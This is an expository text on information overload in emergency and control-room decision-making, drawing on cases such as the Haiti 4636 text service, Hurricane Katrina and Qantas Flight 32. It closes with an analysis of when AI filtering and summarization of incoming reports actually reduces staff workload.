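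### Text messages from Haiti

After an earthquake struck Haiti on 12 January 2010, volunteers handled a large flow of public messages by adding people. Munro (2010) recalls that the existing emergency services had failed but most text messages still got through, so volunteers set up a reporting system based on a free number, 4636. The service began four days after the earthquake, according to iRevolutions' *Ushahidi & The Unprecedented Role of SMS in Disaster Response* (2010), a blog post by a member of the team behind the crisis-mapping website Ushahidi.

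Most of the messages were in Haitian Creole, which few foreign responders could read. ASIS International's *Web 2.0 Helps in Disaster* (2010) reports that roughly 1,000 volunteers around the world translated them. Within a week about 1,000 messages were arriving each day. Meier and Munro report that it took an average of ten minutes to translate a message, categorize it, find its location and return it to responders in Haiti. A team in Boston refined the coordinates and picked out the messages that someone could act on. The US Marines were using the results within two days of the launch.

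On average, there was only about one message per volunteer per day. If each message took ten minutes, the analysts in a center with a staff of 20 would each have needed more than eight hours a day to process them, before any other duties. The speed therefore came from a very large temporary staff, which few emergency operations centers could recruit and organize in a week.

The volunteers processed about 80,000 messages and sent back about 45,000 distinct, relevant reports, a 44% reduction that still left far too many for any official to read. Even with so many helpers, verifying and prioritizing the reports was the most significant challenge, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010). The organizers monitored and sorted them by hand, a makeshift solution that the report considered sufficient. Ten minutes leaves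 little time to check a message with a second source, so the project in effect chose to pass reports on early.

Many messages were useless at first because they didn't give a precise enough location. The software let volunteers reply to the sender and ask for a more precise one, which iRevolutions describes as an important feature. A reply takes little effort and may turn a useless message into one that a rescue crew can act on. An emergency operations center that takes texts from the public should also be able to reply to senders, and could ask whether they saw the event in person.

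There appears to be no reliable count of how many messages led to a rescue or a delivery, and the 45,000 reports are only those that volunteers passed on. *In Haiti's Hour of Need, Texting "4636" Became a Lifeline* (Connell, 2010) reports that volunteers directed the most urgent pleas to the US Coast Guard, the Red Cross and other agencies. Connell also describes bottlenecks in delivering food and medicine, which faster translation could not relieve.

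### What observers have found inside the centers

Researchers who watch staff at work can see problems that an official log would not record. Militello, Patterson and colleagues (2007), in *Information flow during crisis management*, observed two exercises at county emergency operations centers. The teams included people from local government, fire and police departments, hospitals, utilities and the Red Cross. They had to find resources for crews at the scene, arrange transport for casualties and set up shelters.

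*Characterizing and Improving Collaboration and Information-Sharing Across Emergency Preparedness and Response Communities*, by Markus, Fedorowicz and colleagues, draws on observations of emergency operations centers, where the layout of a room could leave some participants unable to see one another, and crowding and noise contributed to misunderstandings. Staff kept in touch with their own organizations mostly by phone and radio. Some had never learned to use the center's information software, or had forgotten their training, because they didn't use it in their daily work.

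When a hospital's representative hears by phone that the emergency room is full, no one else in the center knows until that person types it into the log or tells someone. If the software is unfamiliar and the room is too loud, the representative may do neither, and an ambulance coordinator at the next table will keep sending patients there. A center can reduce this risk by seating a trained log-keeper next to the representatives who receive the most calls, and by using the log software for routine work too.

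New software may fix only part of the problem. Ganji, Savelli and colleagues (2019) observed a county emergency operations center during a large regional exercise and identified the causes of obstacles to information sharing. Two thirds of the obstacles that looked like computer problems did not result from a technology breakdown, so more reliable equipment would have removed at most a third of them. Exercises are imperfect evidence because organizers usually write the incoming messages in advance and nobody is in danger, but they give researchers access that a real disaster seldom allows.

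Centers still struggle with unclear responsibilities and too few staff. In January 2025, the Eaton and Palisades fires killed more than 30 people in Los Angeles County. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), an independent review by a consultancy, examined how county agencies made decisions and warned the public. According to a summary by Los Angeles County (2025), the county's evacuation policies were outdated and contradictory, and did not make clear who was responsible for issuing warnings and orders. The review also called staffing at the county's emergency management office "fundamentally inadequate". WaterISAC's *Eaton and Palisades Fire AAR Highlights Resource Shortages* (2025), a notice from a security network for water utilities, highlights the gaps the review found in real-time information sharing.

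The review covered alerts and evacuations, not every step in handling reports, but it shows how a report can be delayed after staff have received and checked it. If two agencies each expect the other to order an evacuation, neither will act right away on a confirmed report of fire in a neighborhood. An earlier review of the 2018 Woolsey Fire, also in Los Angeles County, found the county's emergency operations center "largely ineffective" at maintaining a shared picture of the situation with its departments and cities (quoted in the Governor's Hurricane Conference's training slides, *From Command to Collaboration*, 2025).

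Much current interest is in better tools. PNNL (2025), a US national laboratory, used exercises to identify 13 technologies likely to help future emergency operations centers, including a dashboard for validating data and systems for sharing information in real time. Such tools might have put the Coast Guard's message on Broderick's screen at 12:51 p.m. The HSOC would also have needed a rule that an unconfirmed report of a breach warranted a phone call, and a person assigned to call, to get the news to Chertoff.

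## Deciding when there is more information than time to read it

Broderick had hundreds of e-mails on the day Hurricane Katrina struck, and the next morning he was still looking for more confirmation before alerting a colleague. Roberts, Misra and Tang write in *Crisis Governance, Emergency Management, and the Digital Revolution* that crisis managers normally have too little reliable information and too much that is irrelevant or wrong. An official in that position must judge whether the next report is worth the time it takes to read. That depends partly on whether extra information makes decisions worse or merely stops improving them.

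### The inverted U

In *Human Information Processing* (1967), the psychologists Schroder, Driver and Streufert proposed that people think best with a moderate amount of information. With very little, they can only guess. As they learn more, they can compare and combine facts, but past some point they combine fewer facts and fall back on simpler rules. A graph of the quality of thinking against the amount of information is shaped like an upside-down U.

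Delay can produce this curve even if nobody gets confused. Suppose an officer is choosing an evacuation route. The first report raises the chance of a successful evacuation by 16 percentage points, and each later report adds half as much as the one before. Each report takes five minutes to read, and that delay lowers the chance by 3 points. The net gain is 13 points after one report, 18 after two, 19 after three and 18 after four, so the best time to act is after the third report, even if the fourth is true and relevant.

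An officer who knew this would stop reading after three reports and lose nothing, however many more arrived. In practice, extra reports make decisions worse because people don't know when to stop reading, or can't tell which reports to skip without reading them.

### What experiments have found

In two experiments published in 2016, US Army researchers and university colleagues tested whether more information improves decisions in a simulated military command post. In the first, 24 civilian employees of an Army laboratory each directed four units around a map of 14 by 14 squares. A new target appeared every 15 seconds, and text messages reported its location. Half of the messages were right and half were off by one square, so participants could narrow down the location by combining them. If one message put a target at C7 and another put it at C9, it had to be at C8. Each participant hunted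 18 targets with one message per target, 18 with five messages and 18 with nine.

The participants took an average of 19.1 seconds to catch a target with one message and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An algorithm that combined all the messages perfectly caught targets much faster with five messages than with one, though the gain seemed to taper off between five and nine. The extra messages were therefore useful, but the participants couldn't take advantage of them.

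At the highest volume, 36 messages arrived every minute, compared with about 26 alarms a minute at Milford Haven. Performance probably held up because the messages about a target were nearly interchangeable, so a participant could read one and ignore the other eight. But an operator who ignores eight of nine alarms may miss the only one about the flare drum.

Performance stayed flat where the inverted-U theory predicts a decline. This doesn't refute the theory, because performance could have peaked at two or three messages, numbers the researchers didn't test, and 24 people may be too few to reveal a small drop.

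In the second experiment, 28 pairs of students split the work. One read the messages and marked likely targets, and the other moved the units. In some pairs both players saw everything, and in the others each saw only what their own role required. Players who saw everything were not significantly faster or slower, but they rated their own awareness of the situation lower (3.04 against 3.32 on a four-point scale) and trusted their partners less (3.42 against 3.76). The awareness ratings may reflect lost confidence more than lost awareness. Among the pairs who saw everything, rounds took longer when the player moving the units had inconsistent timing, sometimes acting well before the partner had marked a target and sometimes long after. The researchers suggested that these players were trying to do both jobs. An official who starts reading the analysts' raw reports runs the same risk.

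Wrong information about the sources hurt performance more than the volume of information did. One source was right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Pairs took 11.2 seconds per target when the screen labeled the sources correctly, 13.2 seconds when it gave no labels, and 17.0 seconds when it swapped them. The difference between correct labels and no labels could be due to chance, but swapped labels clearly slowed the pairs. A center that rates its sources should therefore leave a source unrated if it has no good evidence for a rating. Officials in Washington made a similar mistake during Hurricane Katrina when they trusted the scheduled situation reports more than the Spot Reports that corrected them.

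People can also misjudge how much reading has helped them even when they have enough time. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists and psychology students a man's life history in four installments. After each one, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions and estimated how many they had right. Their average estimate rose from 33% after the first installment to 53% after the last, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%, compared with 20% for guessing. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, more than 90% of them were overconfident by the end, and later studies found overconfidence particularly where accurate judgments are hard to make.

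Oskamp's readers weren't overloaded, and their accuracy didn't fall. They may have done poorly because the case file contained little relevant to the questions. That is less of a problem in a crisis where one phone call from a pilot can establish that a levee has broken. Reading is risky for a decision-maker because it feels like progress even when it isn't. Extra information raised confidence in Oskamp's study and seems to have lowered it in the Army experiment, so confidence is a poor guide to when to stop reading.

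A few experiments did find that more information led to worse decisions. Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn (2009) asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Those who could request every available detail of the temperature forecast made worse decisions than those who received less. Chewning and Harrell (1990) had participants predict companies' financial distress from four, six or eight facts. About a third showed signs of overload, ignoring some of the facts and deciding less consistently. Since the rest did not, an average can hide the people who are struggling, and a supervisor can't assume that everyone in the room has the same limit.

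More information can also help. In *Examining the Impact of Increasing Location-Based Information Fidelity on Command Center Decision-Making*, Cerar (2011) studied a working command center that knew only roughly where its field agents were, then tested more precise locations in a laboratory. Participants with precise locations were more aware of the situation and performed better when their workload was extremely low or extremely high. They may also have micromanaged the agents more. A preliminary trial in the real command center supported these findings. Participants with only rough locations tracked positions by other means, such as marking them on maps, so the precise display probably replaced that work.

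These experiments support the claim that people under time pressure often get no benefit from extra information, even when it is accurate and relevant. Because reading always takes time, that is enough to justify a limit on reading in a crisis. The experiments don't support the stronger claim that more information generally makes decisions worse.

### Quantity or context

Woods, Patterson and Roth (2002), in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload*, argue that the main difficulty is finding what matters in context, rather than the quantity of data. They write that "organisation precedes selectivity", meaning that people can pick out the important data only after someone has arranged the data to show how they relate. They recommend displays that show the relationships, events and contrasts that experts in the field look for.

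Three Mile Island shows how giving operators context differs from cutting alarms. A graph of temperature against pressure, with a line marking the boiling point at each pressure, would have made it obvious that the reactor's water was boiling. Another display would have added to the operators' load if the main problem was the quantity of information, but if the problem was a lack of context, this one could have saved the core even with a hundred alarms sounding.

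The two diagnoses overlap. *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 2001) defines data overload as extreme difficulty in focusing on the significant data and assembling them into a coherent assessment when they are a small part of a vast field. Quantity still matters under this definition, because the same ten reports are easier to find among 40 than among 400.

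An experiment could test whether the main problem is quantity or lack of context by varying the number of reports and their layout independently. Every crew would get the same ten decisive reports, mixed with either 40 or 400 others. Half of the crews would see the reports in order of arrival, and half would see them grouped by place and by the decision they affect. If quantity is the main problem, crews with 400 extra reports should do much worse than crews with 40 in both layouts. If context is the main problem, crews with the grouped layout should do almost as well with 400 as with 40. The researchers would have to choose the groups before writing the scenario so that their knowledge of the answer didn't influence the layout.

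Studies give each side some support. The Louisiana State University experiment with students suggests that both factors matter, since grouping the alarms by priority made a high alarm rate easier to handle. The ethylene plant study by Simonson and colleagues fits the context diagnosis better, because removing nearly all the alarms did little to help operators find a valve that their screens showed in the wrong position. The Army experiment fits either diagnosis, because participants faced more messages and read them in a plain scrolling list. A map that shaded each target's possible squares might have let them use all nine messages.

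The dispute affects what a center should spend money on. Filters and extra staff help with the quantity of reports, while better displays and skilled analysts help put them in context. But reports from an unfamiliar crisis don't arrive already sorted. Someone has to read each one to know where it belongs, so organizing them takes more staff time as the volume grows, and a center that spends only on displays could end up with a map that is two hours out of date.

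### When to stop reading

A decision-maker can avoid much of this difficulty by starting from the decision instead of the pile of reports:

1. Name the decision as a choice between actions.
2. Set a deadline by working back from the harm.
3. List the findings that would change the choice.
4. Decide when nothing still to come could change the choice in time.
5. Keep one person free of operating tasks to watch over the first four steps.

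Suppose a river is due to overflow into a district at 6 p.m., and evacuating the district takes two hours. Staff could keep gathering information about the river indefinitely, but the official in charge must decide by 4 p.m. whether to evacuate. A lower forecast for the river could change that decision, and so could news that the only road out is already under water. Reports about shelters and power cuts would not change it, so they go to the log, however alarming they are. If the next forecast is due at 3:30, the official waits for it. If it is due at 4:30, it will come too late, and the official should order the evacuation as soon as the road is known to be open.

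This list is much shorter than the list of essential questions that a center writes before a crisis, because it covers one decision and isn't needed after that decision is made. It also shows which reports people want only for reassurance. If the official would evacuate regardless of what a report contains, waiting for it can only do harm.

Experienced commanders often decide intuitively, before they have all the information they want. Mishra, Allen and Pearman (2015), in *Understanding decision making during emergencies*, found this among the tactical commanders who coordinate Britain's police, fire and ambulance services at an incident. The official procedure was to assess the threat, list the options, assess each one and eliminate the weaker ones. The official guidance included a caveat that commanders can't always follow the procedure while an incident is changing quickly.

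Psychologists who study experts at work explain this as recognition. An officer who has fought many warehouse fires sees a familiar pattern and knows what to do without comparing options. Recognition is faster than any list, and in a familiar emergency it may be just as good. In an unprecedented crisis, the officer recognizes no pattern or the wrong one, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they saw the pressurizer level rise. The list is most useful then, and it has to be short enough to write in a minute or two.

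### A report that costs more than it can save

Sometimes there is no safe deadline because the harm could begin at any moment. The official then has to compare the cost of waiting with the value of the information. Suppose a levee is leaking, and engineers put the chance that it will fail today at 30%. An inspector can settle the question in twenty minutes. The official rates an unnecessary evacuation at 10 points of harm, a failure with everyone still at home at 100 points, and an evacuation that starts twenty minutes late at 40 points if the levee fails. The expected harm of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their chances:

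| Choice | Harm if the levee fails (30%) | Harm if it holds (70%) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate now | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Don't evacuate | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Wait for the inspection, then choose | 40 | 0 | 12 |

Without the inspection, the best choice is to evacuate now, with an expected harm of 7 points. Even a perfect inspection can prevent only those 7 points, by avoiding an unnecessary evacuation. Waiting for it adds 12 points of expected harm, so the official should evacuate now, even though there is a 70% chance that the levee will hold. If delay adds harm at a steady 2 points a minute if the levee fails, a perfect inspection is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about 12 minutes.

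A less reliable inspection can be worthless even if it takes no time. Suppose the inspector is right 80% of the time, whether the levee is failing or sound. If the inspector reports that it is sound, the chance of failure drops from 30% to just under 10%. That is still above the threshold for acting on an unconfirmed report, which is about 9% when failing to act would do ten times as much harm as acting needlessly. The official should therefore order an evacuation whatever the inspector finds. An inspector who was right 90% of the time could change the decision, but would justify waiting only about six minutes.

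An official can often reduce the loss from waiting. If buses and police get into position during the twenty minutes, a late start might add 15 points of loss instead of 40. The expected loss from waiting is then 4.5 points, and the perfect inspection is worth having if the standby itself adds less than 2.5.

Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely in a crisis, but rough estimates are often good enough for the decision. At a 30% chance of failure, waiting is the worse choice if the delay would do more than about 23 points of harm. So the official only has to judge whether starting twenty minutes late would do more than roughly a quarter of the harm of not evacuating at all. The chance of failure needs more careful judgment, because frightened or tired people may exaggerate or dismiss it.

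### Keeping one person free

Someone has to remember the deadline and the list while everyone else answers phones and alarms. That person should stay free of operating work, question the crew's diagnosis, and warn them when the deadline is near. At Milford Haven, the managers who might have done this were drawn into operating work.

Other research suggests that frequent switching between tasks harms this kind of thinking. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which the more emergency room doctors multitasked, the fewer conclusive diagnoses they made and the more of their patients returned within 24 hours. Another study found that phone notifications worsened performance on a demanding task even when people ignored them. The free person should therefore hand over their phone and let a colleague decide which messages justify an interruption. In a survey of US county emergency managers,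 those who felt more overloaded by digital messages also reported more stress, and those who reported more stress were less inclined to think analytically. Roberts and colleagues want larger samples before relying on the survey, which also can't show whether the overload, the stress or the lower inclination to think analytically came first.

Keeping someone free leaves fewer people to process reports. If 70 reports arrive every hour and each analyst can handle 15, a center with five analysts keeps up, but with four it falls behind by 10 an hour. That delay is probably acceptable when the center faces a major decision, because a small backlog does less harm than a missed deadline. A night shift of two may not be able to spare anyone, but one can stop for a few minutes every half hour and go through the list aloud with the other.

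### Qantas Flight 32, 4 November 2010

The crew of Qantas Flight 32 handled a flood of messages well. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the country's accident investigator, described the flight in *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). The Airbus A380 had left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people aboard. About four minutes after takeoff, at 7,000 feet, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments tore through the left wing, cut wiring, damaged the hydraulic and electrical systems, and caused a fuel leak.

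The pilots heard two bangs. The aircraft's central monitoring display showed a warning that the engine was overheating, then many messages about other systems, some of them confusing. A fire warning appeared for a second or two before reverting to the overheat warning. The pilots tried twice to discharge each of the engine's two fire extinguishers but got no confirmation that either had discharged.

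The captain first held the aircraft at its altitude and heading. He confirmed to the others that he was flying, reduced the thrust by hand when the automatic system failed to, and told the first officer to start the procedures on the display. This let one pilot keep the aircraft under control while another dealt with the messages.

The crew then considered returning immediately, climbing, or circling where they were. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they decided to circle while they worked through the messages, and they told air traffic control that they would need about 30 minutes. In terms of the levee example, they judged that waiting would do little harm, and they recalled reviewing the decision frequently and checking it against the remaining fuel.

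The crew might have changed their plan if they had found that the aircraft could not stop on the runway. The extra pilots on board used a spare laptop to calculate the landing distance, entering the maximum permitted landing weight and nine failed systems. The program gave no result because the distance it calculated was longer than the runway. It had applied its safety margin nine times, once for each failed system. The pilots tried again with the aircraft's actual weight, which was 41 tonnes heavier. At that weight, the program applied the margin only once and calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 meters to spare. A crew without extra pilots might have accepted the first answer or never finished the calculation.

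The pilots checked how the damaged aircraft handled, then landed safely in Singapore. Nobody on board was hurt. The ATSB concluded that the flight crew and cabin crew had managed the event as a competent team, following standard procedures.

Most crews in a control room or emergency operations center lack several of the advantages these pilots had. Five pilots were in the cockpit instead of the usual three for that flight, because one captain was training to assess other pilots and another was supervising him. The display listed the steps to take for each fault it detected, so the first officer seldom had to invent a response. Each pilot also knew who was flying and who was reading. An analyst with a new kind of report has no such list, and the agencies in an emergency operations center may not agree on who decides.

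Above all, the pilots had time. Investigators later found that a short fire had broken out inside a fuel tank in the damaged wing, but that conditions there couldn't sustain it. None of the pilots reported knowing about the fire, so they lacked an important fact when they judged the risk of waiting, and the good outcome was partly due to luck. Later simulator tests showed, though, that the damaged aircraft could still fly safely.

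Other crews can sometimes create this kind of time. At Milford Haven, shutting down the catalytic cracker early would have set off many alarms, but it might have kept conditions at the plant from getting worse while the operators worked out where the liquid was going. During a flood, an emergency operations center can move people off the lowest streets first, so that a late decision about the rest of the district does less harm.

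## Using AI to filter and summarize

The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had time to work through their messages, but a crew with less time needs fewer of them. Suppression rules can reduce the number of alarms shown, but they can't handle a resident's description of a flooded street. A large language model can handle such a description because it is a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write ordinary language. Whether it reduces the crew's work depends on how long people spend reading and checking what it writes.

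### What AI can do with incoming reports

Suppose a city is flooding and its emergency operations center receives 600 reports an hour. AI software can merge the duplicates, rank the reports, group them by likely cause, summarize them, and answer questions about them.

Merging reports is hard because callers describe the same event in different words. One caller says that water is over the Mill Street bridge, and another says that the crossing by the old mill has gone under. A search for matching words would miss the connection, but a language model will often find it. The merged entry should keep both sources attached, as it would if an analyst had merged the reports by hand.

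Ranking puts a report of a possible dam failure ahead of one about a blocked side street. It doesn't reduce the number of reports, so it saves time only if staff leave the bottom of the list unread.

An AI that groups alarms by cause might attribute power cuts in three streets, a dead traffic light and a stopped drainage pump to one failed substation, but this is only a guess. If the pump stopped because its motor flooded, the water will keep rising after engineers repair the substation.

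*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these functions in a design for a control room at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. The software would group unusual readings into incidents. A separate program, trained on past incidents that experts had labeled, would rate each incident as information, a warning or critical. A language model would use the rating to decide what to present first and how to word its advice, but it could not change the rating. This precaution is sensible because a confidently worded paragraph could otherwise make a minor fault look urgent. The team had not yet tested the design.

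A summary replaces many reports with one short text, while a question-answering system keeps the reports in storage and draws on them when someone asks, for instance, which roads to the hospital are open. The CERN assistant would show the passages behind each answer, along with the version and date of each document, so that an operator could spot an outdated procedure. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes connecting ChatGPT to a laboratory model of a reactor's cooling loops, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. ChatGPT turns sensor readings and simulation results into plain-language analysis and safety recommendations. The paper's main accuracy figure, an average error of about 1.4 degrees Celsius, is for a different program that forecasts temperatures, so it doesn't measure whether the assistant would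 help operators make better decisions.

An AI assistant that responds only to questions takes up attention only when someone wants an answer, but it can't help a person who doesn't know what to ask. Kern and colleagues describe the 2013 fire at a fertilizer facility in West, Texas, which firefighters approached as an ordinary building fire. They did not know how quickly it could set off the ammonium nitrate stored there, and the explosion killed several of them. An assistant could have explained the danger in seconds, but nobody fighting what seemed to be a routine fire had a reason to ask about explosions. For a hazard like that, the software would have to send a warning without being asked, and every such message adds to what the crew must read.

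### Simon's condition

Simon (1971), in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, concluded that a new information-processing unit, whether a computer or an office full of people, relieves the attention of the rest of an organization only if it takes in more information that others used to receive than it gives out. In his words, it helps only "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks". *Information and Attention*, an essay that quotes Simon's lecture at length, includes a version of this condition that is easier to measure. A unit can save attention by turning its input into output that "demands fewer hours of attention than the input".

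*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes Simon's account of a foreign office that chose the wrong remedy for information overload. Its teleprinters fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world, so it bought much faster printers. Apparently no one asked whether the people who read the messages, including the foreign minister, could handle the larger volume. Similarly, a faster alarm printer at Three Mile Island would have kept a better record without giving the operators more time to read it.

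The condition concerns the attention of everyone outside the new unit. In Haiti, volunteers spent about ten minutes on each text message and cut 80,000 messages to 45,000 reports. That took over 13,000 hours, far longer than skimming the messages would have taken. But separate responders were running the rescue, and they received fewer messages, in a language they could read. Software can do the same job without the volunteers, so the only time that matters is what the center's own staff spend on the output.

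### Calculating the net load

Simon's condition becomes a test once a center measures a few times and counts. Suppose *n* reports would take *t* minutes each to read. The software turns them into *m* summaries that take *r* minutes each to read, and staff check a share *q* of the summaries, spending *v* minutes on each check. The tool reduces the load when

*m* × (*r* + *q* × *v*) < *n* × *t*

The net load of an AI tool depends on how much staff time its output takes compared with the time the original reports would have taken.

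In the flooding city, 600 reports arrive each hour and each takes 30 seconds to read, so reading them all takes five hours of analysts' time. Without the tool, the center's three analysts can read 360 of them in an hour, leaving 240 unread.

Now suppose the software turns the 600 reports into 60 summaries, each covering ten reports and taking a minute to read. A check takes six minutes. The work per hour depends heavily on how many summaries the analysts check:

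| Share of summaries checked | Reading | Checking | Total analyst-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One quarter | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| One third | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| One half | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Two thirds | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Three analysts can keep up if they check no more than one third of the summaries. If they check half, the tool still reduces the load from five hours to four, but they finish only 45 of the 60 summaries, leaving a backlog of 15 that cover 150 reports. That is better than the 240 reports left unread without the tool, but it does not end the overload. If they check more than two thirds, the center would be better off without the tool.

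A full check realistically takes an analyst six minutes, five to read the ten original reports and perhaps one to compare them with the summary. Checking every summary this way is bound to take longer than reading the reports without the tool, because the analyst has to read the summaries as well. The tool therefore saves time only when staff accept summaries without a full check.

An operations center can make AI summaries faster to check by linking every statement to the sentence it came from in the original reports. An analyst might then check a summary in two minutes, and three analysts could check 60 summaries in an hour. This check finds statements that the reports don't support, but it won't reveal a report that the summary left out, because nothing in the summary links to it.

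The analysts also have to choose which summaries to check. If 5% contain a serious error, three of each hour's 60 summaries will be wrong, and checking a random quarter of the 60 will catch fewer than one of those three on average. Analysts should first check the summaries that could change a pending decision. If an official is about to order an evacuation, for example, a summary about the only road out needs a full check, while one about damaged shops can wait.

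The formula assumes that the twentieth check is as careful as the first. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) instead concludes that oversight of AI is only as good as a person's capacity to carry it out, and proposes measuring team members' cognitive load through the software they already use. A center without such a system could rotate its checkers and occasionally plant a known error in a summary. If a checker catches these errors at the start of a shift but misses them four hours later, the later checks are achieving little despite taking six minutes each.

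### A trial with operators

Finding out whether a tool helps a crew make decisions requires a trial, not just a formula for whether they have time to use it. Amazu and colleagues ran one in a simulated formaldehyde plant and analyzed data from 21 people in each of two groups, which differed only in whether they had AI support. The AI system listed recovery steps that resembled the written procedure but were much shorter and suited to the situation at hand.

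In the first scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the operator had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the operator had to switch to a backup that started slowly. In both scenarios, the AI group reacted sooner and restored the pressure faster. In the first scenario, they also opened fewer procedures, so they had less to read.

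They also had fewer alarms in both scenarios, probably because they dealt with the fault before it could set off more alarms. The net-load formula doesn't include this benefit because it treats the number of incoming items as fixed, but a tool that helps an operator fix a problem early can reduce that number. In a control room, this could matter more than any saving in reading time.

However, the AI group did not make significantly fewer errors in either scenario, and about the same share of each group failed. The advice made people faster, and in the second scenario it also made their settings more accurate and the consequences for the plant less serious.

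In the third scenario, the cooling fault with the alarm flood, the only significant difference the researchers found was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. In their discussion, they mention lower recovery times "across all scenarios", but they did not measure recovery time in this one because only the field crew could repair the fault.

This result doesn't establish that AI support fails in alarm floods. The scenario differed from the others in more than its number of alarms, because even the best advice could not shorten the repair and the operator could only hold the temperature down in the meantime. The groups were also so small that, if about half of each group failed, the two failure rates would have had to differ by around 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. The AI group's error rate could have been considerably lower or higher than the other group's without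 the experiment showing it. Amazu and colleagues reasonably concluded that operators should not rely too heavily on such systems in complex situations, but their results are also compatible with a useful improvement from AI support.

The participants also faced only faults that the system's designers had prepared it for, so the trial did not test how the system would perform with unforeseen faults.

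A better trial would give every crew the same fault, once with few other alarms and once with many, and provide AI support to half the crews in each condition. Comparing the benefit of AI support between the two conditions would show how the alarm flood affects that benefit. The CERN team plans some useful measurements for its pilot, including how long operators take to diagnose a fault with and without the assistant, how often they call an expert, and questionnaires on workload and trust. Operators would also mark each of the assistant's suggestions as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Faults that the assistant missed would not lower this accuracy score, so the team would need to count them by comparing the assistant's output with a separate record of faults.

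### Sorting security alerts

Security operations centers are a natural place to use AI because most of their alerts are harmless. Ndichu and colleagues studied 45 analysts at one organization who had access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, for ten months. The analysts sent it 3,090 queries, or about seven per analyst per month. The most common uses were asking what a computer command did (31%) and writing or editing text (22%). About 41% of interactions were one-off questions, and only some analysts kept using the model regularly.

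These analysts used the model for reference and help with writing, and did the investigating themselves. This modest use easily passes Simon's test, because an analyst who asks about an unfamiliar command wants the answer and would otherwise have to look it up. The study doesn't show how letting the model sort alerts would have affected the queue, and its figures may reflect the habits of one organization or the limits of an older model.

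*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports on a benchmark, a test using cases with known answers, in which four models had to separate real attacks from false alarms in two datasets. GPT-5 recognized nearly all the false alarms while still scoring high on the real attacks. The more advanced models consistently did better than the weaker ones, so a center can't assume that every language model is good enough.

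At least one of the test sets contained only 30 false alarms. A model that gets all 30 right could still have a true error rate of nearly 10%. Suppose a center receives 10,000 alerts a day, and each one that reaches an analyst takes 15 minutes. Analysts would spend 25 hours a day on harmless alerts if the model wrongly passed on 1% of them, and 250 hours if it passed on 10%. Either would be far less work than investigating every alert, but a center with five analysts could handle only the 25 hours.

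The test was also easier than the job because each alert came with a selected recording of network traffic, so the model didn't have to work out where to look. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that removes this help. The AI system starts from a single alert and has to search the center's log system for evidence before deciding whether to close the alert or pass it on, much as a first-tier analyst would. In October 2026, the paper still described the reliability of language models at this work as "largely underexplored."

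An analyst can't judge a model's accuracy from how clear its explanations are. Ndichu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and others of LogPrompt, which uses a language model to find and explain anomalies in computer logs. Six experts rated its output between 4.19 and 4.50 out of 5 for ease of interpretation, but it scored no higher than 0.45 out of 1 at detecting anomalies as they occurred. The detection score combines the share of real anomalies that the system finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. If the two were equal, the system would miss more than half of the anomalies, and more than half of its warnings would be false. Newer models probably do better, but this gap is a good reason to measure accuracy separately from how convincing an explanation sounds.

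### Scoring a summary

A summary of disaster messages can leave out something important or add something that no message supports. A center should measure these errors separately before it relies on a tool, because they need different checks and do different kinds of harm.

To count omissions, staff first read a set of messages and list the facts that officials would need. To count inventions, they go through the summary and look for the source of each statement. For example, take the reports on New Orleans's levees that existed by late afternoon on the day Hurricane Katrina struck. The essential facts included a breach at the Industrial Canal, another at the 17th Street Canal, people trapped in attics, and the governor's tentative statement that the levees had held. Suppose a tool produces this summary:

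"Several agencies report a breach at the Industrial Canal. Water in the Ninth Ward is 3 to 8 feet deep. Crews are closing the gap."

The summary's first two statements have sources, but the third is made up. The summary also omits three of the four essential facts. An analyst who traced each statement to its source would quickly find that the claim about repair crews has none, but might never learn about the second breach.

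A single accuracy score would hide this difference and could favor the wrong tool, because a very cautious tool can avoid inventing facts by writing almost nothing. Short summaries have to leave out most of their source material, so staff should ask only whether a missing fact could have changed a decision. The second breach could have, because it put other districts in danger. The invented repair crews could do as much harm if an official delayed an evacuation because of them.

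Katrina is useful for explaining the method but would be a poor real test, because a language model may have been trained on published accounts of the disaster and could fill in the second breach from those instead of the messages. A center should use messages from its own past incidents or from unpublished exercises, and give the same messages to an analyst with the same deadline. The analyst will miss facts too, especially at the end of a shift, so a tool that misses fewer may be worth having even if it is far from perfect.

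### Costs that the formula leaves out

The net-load formula measures only time, so a tool can easily score well on it by discarding the most important report of the day, because staff spend no time reading or checking a report they never receive.

People who rely on an AI filter are likely to make errors of omission, where they fail to act because the software didn't alert them. FirstEnergy's operators made this error in 2003, when their alarm software stopped and they took the silence as a sign that the grid was healthy. When an AI filter drops one report, the omission is harder to notice than a complete failure because everything else still arrives. If officials keep receiving accurate summaries about roads and shelters, they have no reason to suspect that the tool left out a report of a leaking dam.

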